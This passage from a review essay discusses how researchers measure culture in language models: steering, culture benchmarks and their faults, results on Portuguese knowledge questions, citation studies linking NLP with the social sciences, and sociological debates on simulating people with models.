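Researchers can also compare how different groups appear in the same texts. Nelson and Einhorn describe a study in which Nelson combined vectors for race and gender to represent Black women and white women in nineteenth-century narratives from the American South. Both groups were closer to words about the home than men were, but Black women were closer to words about the economy and white women to words about culture. A vector for women or for Black people alone would not have revealed this difference.

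Newer models represent a word differently in each context, which is closer to how people understand language. But they learn from writing from so many cultures that Nelson and Einhorn ask whether such a model can still represent any particular one.

They have two reasons for doubt. Studies have repeatedly found that simulated people's answers vary too little, and the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed in 2024, holds that more capable models converge on the same internal representation of the world. If the hypothesis is right, uniformity might get worse as models improve. But two models with identical internal representations could still both contain an accurate account of how opera lovers differ from country fans. The evidence that simulated answers vary too little is much stronger than the evidence that this convergence is the cause.

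Nelson and Einhorn consider two ways to recover a point of view. One is steering, which means finding the internal feature linked to a concept and amplifying it. When they amplified a feature for cats in Gemma, an open model from Google, its output began to relate everything to cats, and it became incoherent when they amplified the feature further. The concept of a cat is much simpler than the outlook of a nineteenth-century abolitionist, and they say nobody has yet confirmed that steering can produce a genuine social perspective.

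The other approach is to train a model only on texts from one period or community, as researchers once did with embeddings. Talkie-1930, for example, was trained on writing from before 1931. Yet when Nelson and Einhorn tried it, its output often seemed to reflect the assumptions of the late nineteenth century. Nobody can survey people from 1930 to check how well the model matches their outlook. A model of a living community would be easier to check, because members of that community could rate the same words as the model.

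### Thick description

Anthropologists who follow Clifford Geertz have a more basic objection. They think scoring culture removes the context that makes it culture, a problem that better items or vectors wouldn't solve. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) explains this by contrasting Geertz's thick description with thin description, which records behaviour without its context.

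Their example is the Kula ring, an exchange that the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski studied in the Trobriand Islands. The islanders crossed dangerous waters in small boats to trade necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. Malinowski's account showed that the objects carried prestige. Without that explanation, a record of the trades and their market value would make the voyages look irrational.

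The music survey loses context in a similar way. Geertz might not recognize a table of 17 genres as a description of anyone's culture, because it doesn't show what opera means to the people who said yes to it.

Kommers and colleagues are less strict. They treat thick and thin as matters of degree and accept that numbers can capture some context. They also see language models as a possible solution, because a model can write and read far more verbal descriptions than a team of ethnographers could. In this role the model is a research tool instead of the subject being measured. They offer this as a position and name several unsolved problems, including how to preserve context and more than one interpretation.

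The simulated music lovers are a reason to be cautious about this. When the models lacked information about a person, they used stereotypes instead. Researchers could see the error because they had survey percentages to compare with the answers. A fluent paragraph about what gospel music means to a woman in Georgia would be much harder to check, and a reader might find it more convincing.

### Culture as something people do

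Linguists and computer scientists who study language in its social setting raise the objection in *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025). They surveyed the limitations acknowledged in 57 papers on culture and language technology. The most common was covering too few cultures, which came up in 40% of the papers. Categories that hid variation within groups came up in 28%, and data that couldn't reflect cultural change in 12%. They think these problems keep returning because the field has no theory of what culture is.

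In the theory they recommend, which comes from sociocultural linguistics, people create identity as they interact. Someone who is a Catholic, a nurse and a Midwesterner can make one of these identities matter in a particular conversation by choosing certain words. Linguists call the link between a form of speech and a social meaning indexicality. An American who says "pop" instead of "soda" gives listeners a clue that she comes from the Midwest. Once people notice the link, they can use it deliberately, for instance to imitate a Midwesterner or to sound like a local.

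The statement "Midwesterners say pop" is then itself a piece of culture, separate from what Midwesterners say. Zhou and colleagues use this distinction to criticize researchers who collect statements about groups from the internet and treat them as cultural knowledge. They argue that these methods can only capture stereotypes, meaning the associations that people who write about a group make with it.

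The argument about the source of the evidence is strong, but a stereotype in this sense can still be true, and researchers can check it with a survey. The results for music fit the argument well. The models exaggerated women's liking for Broadway musicals, which people talk about, and nearly erased their liking for country music, a preference that contradicts the stereotype. Zhou and his co-authors propose a more modest goal for most current work, localization, or adapting a system to the people who will use it without claiming that it understands their culture.

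### Twenty benchmarks and six faults

AlKhamissi and colleagues tested how far such criticisms apply by reading 20 hand-picked benchmarks. They found four framings of culture. Value surveys treat culture as preference. Benchmarks that treat it as knowledge cover facts such as foods and holidays, while those that treat it as dynamics cover how people convey meaning in a particular dialogue or story. Tests for stereotypes treat culture as bias. Most of the prominent benchmarks used knowledge or preference.

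They also looked for six faults. Their table has 21 rows, although the paper refers to 20 benchmarks.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Rows with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Platform bias | The data come from sites whose users are mostly Western, urban and male | 20 |
| Annotators as representatives | A few people's judgements stand for a whole group | 16 |
| Moral simplification | Moral judgements become ratings or yes-or-no answers | 7 |
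| Nation as culture | Country borders define the groups | 6 |
| Assumed consensus | The majority's answer counts as the correct one | 6 |
| Lack of context | Questions have no historical or social setting | 4 |

Equating nations with cultures is far from the most common fault here, though it is the most familiar complaint about Hofstede. CDEval, which uses Hofstede's dimensions, has five of the six faults. But these counts are one team's judgements, and they don't always match the team's own text. For example, the team criticizes CASA and BBQ, a test for stereotypes, in the text for lacking context, but doesn't mark either for this fault in the table. A fault that applies to 20 of 21 rows also can't help anyone choose between benchmarks.

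### Building something better

AlKhamissi and her co-authors want communities to help design benchmarks, and they want those benchmarks to use scenarios that supply context and to record disagreement instead of a single correct answer. An evaluator could reply that a benchmark has to be reproducible and its scores comparable, neither of which ethnographers promise.

The Portuguese dataset from Branco and colleagues shows that insiders can write a repeatable test. Nine students who had grown up in Portugal wrote questions that anyone educated there should be able to answer, and a separate team checked them. The students decided what counted as Portuguese culture. They were told not to name the country, because people don't do so in ordinary conversation. "Who was the first king?" was an acceptable question. The dataset has 327 questions with short answers that a program can check.

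For comparison, the researchers adapted 232 questions from BLEnD, a large benchmark of everyday knowledge in 16 countries. AlKhamissi's team praises BLEnD for involving communities, but Branco's team criticizes it for turning questions about one country into templates for others, which led to a question about what people in China eat for Thanksgiving. The researchers tested Llama models and Gervásio, versions of those models trained further in Portuguese. They also ran both tests with an added instruction to assume a Portuguese cultural context.

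| Correct answers (%) | New questions | New questions, with instruction | BLEnD-style questions | BLEnD-style, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B | 39.8 | 60.9 | 51.7 | 53.4 |
| Llama 70B | 25.7 | 63.3 | 50.0 | 51.3 |
| Gervásio 8B | 11.3 | 38.5 | 41.8 | 42.7 |
| Llama 8B | 9.8 | 40.4 | 40.5 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.8 | 77.7 | 55.2 | 54.7 |

The larger Gervásio beat the larger Llama by 14 percentage points on the new questions, but by less than 2 on the BLEnD-style questions. Branco and his co-authors conclude that their design is better at identifying a model that specializes in a culture. Almost all the evidence for this comes from the larger pair, since the smaller models were only five questions apart.

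The instruction also changes how to interpret the 14 points. When the models were told that the questions were about Portugal, both Llamas scored slightly higher than the Gervásios, and Gemini scored highest of all. Gervásio's advantage therefore came from treating Portugal as the default setting, not from greater knowledge of the country. That default helps users in Lisbon but would be wrong for a user in Angola who asks the same question in Portuguese. The scores were also low partly because the guidelines favoured questions that ChatGPT and similar models got wrong.

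Tests designed by a community can therefore be repeatable, but they limit what evaluators can compare. Evaluators can rank models on the Portuguese questions, but a model that scored 40% on these and 40% on a set by Basque writers would not necessarily know the two cultures equally well. Comparing cultures requires common questions, which have to be chosen by someone outside at least some of those cultures. The students' dataset also can't measure values, because it excludes matters on which Portuguese people disagree. The guidelines give "Who is right in the debate over the legalization of abortion?" as an example of an unacceptable question.

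Evaluators can repeat a scenario exactly if its wording is fixed. Didenko's team, for example, got fairly stable rankings from 224 scenarios. AlKhamissi's group would go further and observe how a model negotiates between competing norms in an open-ended interaction. Such a conversation would go differently each time, and scripting the other person's replies to make it repeatable would remove most of the negotiation.

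The evaluator's objection is weakest against recording disagreement, because a file that stores every annotator's answer is as repeatable as one that stores only the majority's. GlobalOpinionQA already compares models with the full spread of survey answers. AlKhamissi and her co-authors also point to FLEAD, a training method rather than a benchmark of culture, which models each annotator separately so that minority views don't disappear. They add that it depends on information about annotators that is often missing and leaves out communities without internet access.

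They mainly propose that social scientists help lead every stage of the work, from defining the problem to interpreting the results. They describe this as an ongoing project and present no benchmark built that way from start to finish. Branco's team compared its design with an existing one, but only for factual questions about one country. Neither group tested whether a model that scores well gives people better help.

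## What each discipline takes from the other

Citations give a rough idea of how much computer scientists read in the social sciences. In *We are Who We Cite*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023) counted about 3.1 million citations in 76,745 papers from 1965 to 2022 on natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. They sorted the cited papers into 23 fields with a classifier that was 86% accurate.

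Computer science received 81.8% of the citations, linguistics 7.6%, mathematics 2.8%, psychology 2.6% and sociology 1.0%. Computer science's share grew from about 54% in 1990 to 83% in 2020.

### How widely language researchers read

To express the spread of citations as one number, Wahle and colleagues used

diversity = 1 − Σ p²,

where p is the share of citations that goes to a field, and the sum runs over all 23 fields. If a paper sends eight of its ten citations to computer science and two to linguistics, its diversity is 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32. A paper that cites only one field scores 0, and one that cites all 23 equally scores 0.96.

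According to the paper's abstract, diversity fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022. These figures appear to measure who reads language researchers, not what they read, because the body of the paper gives almost the same figures, 0.59 and 0.31, for incoming citations. The diversity of the researchers' own reading fell less, by 0.18 between 1980 and 2020, while the average for all fields rose by 0.08.

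The index also seems inconsistent with the percentages. Applying the formula to the overall shares above gives about 0.32, but the paper reports 0.57. The growing share of computer science is therefore more reliable evidence of narrowing than the index.

Some narrowing is normal for a young field that is building its own literature. In 1980, only 5% of the citations in these papers went to other papers on language processing. By 2020 the share was 40%, and by 2022 the field cited itself about as much as the average field does. Psychology's low share is harder to excuse, because it is five percentage points below psychology's share in the average field. The data end in 2022, when researchers had only just begun giving value surveys to language models.

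### Which psychology they use, and how they misuse it

*The Incomplete Bridge* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers the next two years. It identified 3,962 papers on language models at seven leading AI venues, nearly all from 2023 and 2024. About a quarter of them (1,006) cited psychology, and together these cited 2,544 psychology publications.

Two areas of psychology received the most citations: psychological measurement and decision-making, and the neural and cognitive mechanisms of learning. Research on language came next, followed by social cognition, which includes morality and culture. Education and clinical psychology received far fewer.

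Psychological measurement is popular among AI researchers, but perhaps not because they have learned to ask what a test measures. Of the ten most-cited publications, three (by Fleiss, Cohen and Spearman) supply statistics for how well raters agree or how closely two rankings match, and a fourth introduced the Likert scale for rating attitudes. A researcher can cite Cohen to report that two annotators mostly agreed without considering construct validity.

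The most-cited theory was dual-process theory, which distinguishes quick, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want, came second. (The counts are approximate, because GPT-4.1 decided from titles and abstracts which theories a publication involved.)

Jiang and colleagues then examined how AI researchers used theory of mind, and described four kinds of misuse.

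| Misuse | Example |
|---|---|
| Overgeneralizing a concept | Treating two tasks as equivalent when one asks what a person believes and the other asks what a person thinks someone else believes |
| Citing only the famous studies | Citing classic work on chimpanzees and autistic children, but not a study of the stages in which children acquire the ability, which would suit research on a model's development better |
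| Misrepresenting findings | Using where young children look as evidence of an implicit theory of mind, without mentioning that psychologists dispute this interpretation |
| Citing at second hand | Relying on another AI paper's summary of the autism study, and so missing its controls and its sample |

The study doesn't report how often each kind occurs, and all its examples concern one theory, but similar cases occur in research on machine values. Evaluators who compare a model's scores on Schwartz's ten values with national averages overgeneralize a theory about individuals. Those who describe Hofstede's official country scores as results of the VSM 2013 misrepresent where the scores came from.

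Jiang and colleagues also list Hofstede's dimensions among the theories that AI researchers have neglected, and suggest using them to adapt a chatbot's language and tone to its users' cultural backgrounds. This recommendation is questionable because applying country averages to individual users would repeat the ecological fallacy.

### Studying culture without defining it

In *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 90 papers and reported that none tried to define culture explicitly. A university article about the review, MBZUAI's *The challenge of culture and bias in LLMs*, adds that any definitions the papers did offer were "extremely broad".

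The reviewers therefore sorted the papers by their proxies, meaning what researchers had measured in place of culture. Some proxies are demographic, such as country or language, and others are semantic, such as food or values. A study that asks a model about breakfast in Arabic uses both kinds, language and food. In terms of the four levels of measurement, these researchers had gone straight from the background concept to the instrument without defining culture, though definitions were easy to find. *Survey of Cultural Awareness in Language Models* (Pawar, Park and colleagues), for example, takes its definitions from anthropology and psychology.

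The field has since grown quickly. *CULTUREMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) analyses over 375 papers, more than half of them from 2025. It doesn't define culture either, and relies on researchers' own descriptions of their work as cultural. Most of the papers contributed a dataset, usually built from crowdworkers' contributions, native speakers' knowledge, websites or text written by language models. Fewer datasets drew on value surveys or on theories such as Hofstede's and Schwartz's. Chakraborty and colleagues suspect that researchers have chosen convenience over conceptual rigour.

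More than 100 of the survey's datasets test knowledge of a culture, while just over 50 concern behaviour that fits that culture's values. Hofstede's dimensions are therefore well known in research on values but don't dominate research on culture as a whole. The survey can't show what sociologists contributed, because it left out papers whose main contribution was sociological.

### Why country scores crossed over more readily than habitus

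Evaluators have often used Hofstede's dimensions and the World Values Survey (WVS), but studies that apply Bourdieu's habitus or Swidler's tool kit to language models are rare and recent. Sociology's 1.0% share of citations fits this impression, though a direct count of citations to Hofstede, Bourdieu and Swidler would be better evidence.

The best-supported explanation for why evaluators use Hofstede and the WVS is that both supply results for dozens of countries, which evaluators can compare with a model's answers. Swidler published no list of repertoires by country. Researchers compared models' VSM 2013 answers with Hofstede's official scores even though the questionnaire doesn't reproduce those scores in people. This is what one would expect if researchers chose the scores because they were available.

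Free questionnaires probably helped too, but ready-made translations seem less important. Masoud's group used the official translations of the VSM 2013, but Arora's group, one of the first, translated its questions with software, and Tao's group asked its questions only in English. Free data can't be the whole explanation, because the survey of Americans' musical tastes dates from 2012 and Ma's team didn't publish its comparison with language models until 2026.

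Machine learning researchers also like to summarize results in a single number, but sociologists had numbers to offer too. Kozlowski and his co-authors scored each word for its association with wealth, using a kind of program that computer scientists had invented. Developers can treat a country score as a target, rightly or wrongly, but they can't use a word's wealth score to judge which model is better.

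Theory of mind also came with ready-made tests (short stories with correct answers), which made it easy to turn into a benchmark. Dual-process theory received even more citations, but AI researchers often used it as an idea rather than a test, for example to justify adding a slow planning step to a model's quick answers. So ready-made tests help explain what researchers borrow for evaluation, but not everything they borrow.

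Once one group has adapted a questionnaire, others can reuse its work without consulting the original discipline. A later study of multilingual models reused sentences from Arora's group, and two papers from 2026 followed Tao's procedure. This reuse explains why a method persists, but not why researchers first chose it.

Two other explanations are mostly conjecture. One is that machine learning conferences leave too little time for interviews or fieldwork. Jiang and colleagues offer a similar guess, which they label speculation, about education and clinical psychology, where studies are slow and the data are often private. Zhou's and AlKhamissi's groups did publish papers based on sociocultural linguistics and anthropology at such conferences, but those papers mainly criticized existing work, which takes less time than fieldwork.

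The other conjecture is that commercial interests encourage the use of Hofstede's scheme. The Culture Factor, the consultancy that maintains the scheme's country scores, would benefit if companies had their chatbots audited against those scores. Such audits can't explain how the scheme entered the research, because Arora's group had already used it in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. They might have helped keep it in use since then, but that would need evidence, such as researchers who learned of the scheme from an audit.

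### Models as subjects and as instruments

Social scientists have simulated people on computers since the first programmable computers, according to Holme and Tsvetkova (2025) in *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences*. Language models gave social scientists both a new tool and a new thing to study.

The same answer can be an error for one of these two uses and a finding for the other. When simulated women like Broadway musicals far more than real women do, a researcher who wanted to save the cost of a survey has bad data, but a sociologist who studies how people write about gender has learned something about the stereotypes that the model absorbed.

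*Simulating Subjects* (Kozlowski and Evans, 2025) discusses using models as stand-ins for human participants, on the premise that a model trained on vast amounts of online text has learned how different groups think and write. The poor results with American music lovers and Lithuanian employees suggest that researchers still need human data to check the models' answers.

Political scientists face a related problem with statistics. Madden (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, warns that a model's output can look like that of a Bayesian analysis, in which a researcher updates the probabilities of hypotheses as evidence comes in. A model also produces probabilities, and its answers change when the prompt supplies more information. But a model that predicts well may still be badly wrong about how uncertain its predictions are.

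Suppose a researcher asks a model the same yes-or-no question 1,000 times and gets 700 yeses. The usual formula gives a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) = 0.014,

or 1.4 percentage points. In a survey of 1,000 randomly chosen people, this would indicate how far the result might be from the population's true share. For the model, it shows only how precisely the researcher knows the model's rate of yeses to that prompt. The population's share could be 40%, and asking the model another 9,000 times wouldn't reveal it.

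*Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues, 2026) argues for studying groups of models. It points out that models bring knowledge and social assumptions from their training and also adapt to the text they are given. A questionnaire given to one model at a time could therefore miss what several models do together. For example, five models that each recommend caution when asked alone might recommend taking a risk after discussing the question with one another.

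### Sociology's trouble with language

Castelle (2026), in *Is Language Social Action?*, thinks sociologists are poorly prepared for this because their discipline has a "linguistic deficit". The essay appeared in the journal *Sociologica* in August 2026, part of a debate about whether AI could make possible a "social physics" that predicts society as physicists predict the motion of objects.

Castelle starts with the history of sociology. Marx, Weber and Durkheim paid little attention to the details of speech. In the 1960s Erving Goffman and Harold Garfinkel studied everyday talk closely, but mainly to learn how people keep social life in order. Most sociologists outside conversation analysis, the small subfield that grew out of this work, took the study of talk no further.

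Computational social scientists gave language an even smaller role. In their classic simulations, simple agents follow rules to trade, cooperate or move to another neighbourhood, but never speak. Researchers who analysed text mostly treated it as data about something else, such as public opinion. Castelle instead draws on linguistic anthropology to treat speaking as a way of acting on other people. A promise or an insult changes a relationship as well as describing a state of mind.

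Castelle illustrates the change with two simulated towns. In the computer game *The Sims*, a character is a set of numbers for needs such as hunger and hygiene, and acts by picking a nearby object that will satisfy one of those needs. In Smallville, which Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023, each character starts with a paragraph of memories, and ChatGPT generates the text that determines what the character says and does.

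The historical argument is fairly convincing, although it relies on Castelle's reading of the discipline rather than a count. The essay's notes also mention exceptions, including French research that treats written statements as social acts. Smallville is weaker support for the claim that language is social action. Its characters act through language because their designers gave them no other way, so the simulation can't show how much of human society depends on language. Castelle acknowledges that models have no bodies and can't keep learning from each interaction, and leaves open how well such simulations fit existing theories of action.

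If Castelle is right, a person's survey answer is also something said to somebody. "Religion is very important to me" can be a report of a belief, a show of respectability or a small act of defiance towards the interviewer. A model's answer has a different setting, but a sociology that explained people's answers well would be better placed to interpret a model's.

In the same debate, Pardo-Guerra (2026) criticizes the hope for a predictive science of society. *Machine Demons* argues that enthusiasts confuse Auguste Comte's nineteenth-century idea of a social physics with Pierre-Simon Laplace's picture of a universe that anyone with enough data and computing power could predict exactly.

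### What each side says the other gets wrong

Many of the complaints about computer scientists come from computer scientists. Wahle and colleagues say that researchers in their own field read too narrowly, and Adilazuarda and colleagues reported the missing definitions. Jiang's team, which includes AI researchers and a psychologist, says that AI researchers reduce complicated theories to labels they can quantify. The team also objects to borrowing psychological terms after the fact to explain how a model works. In psychology, attention is a complex process, but a language model's "attention" is a calculation of how relevant the words in a text are to one another. Using the same word for both doesn't help anyone predict what a model will do.

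*How social theory missed a Copernican moment with large language models* uses educational theories of attention as one of three examples of ideas that could have informed questions about the design of language models. Agirdag argues that the opportunity was missed because social theory has rarely been a "design-shaping interlocutor" for the people building the models, though he doesn't claim that the theories contained blueprints. But engineers built successful models without these theories, so it is hard to know whether earlier conversations would have changed anything.

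Computer scientists also object to the borrowed methods. Branco's team thinks survey statistics are the wrong way to identify what belongs to a culture, and Sühr's team wants evaluators to stop giving models human tests. The second objection conflicts with advice from Jiang and colleagues to start with psychology's standard measures whenever possible.

The evidence on response bias and factor structure supports Sühr's team when the aim is to describe a model's own traits. Jiang's advice works better for psychologists' methods of checking a test than for the tests themselves. An evaluator who writes new questions for chatbots still has to check whether rewording them changes the scores and whether the scores predict the chatbots' behaviour. Contreras's questionnaire was written for models but predicted their behaviour poorly.
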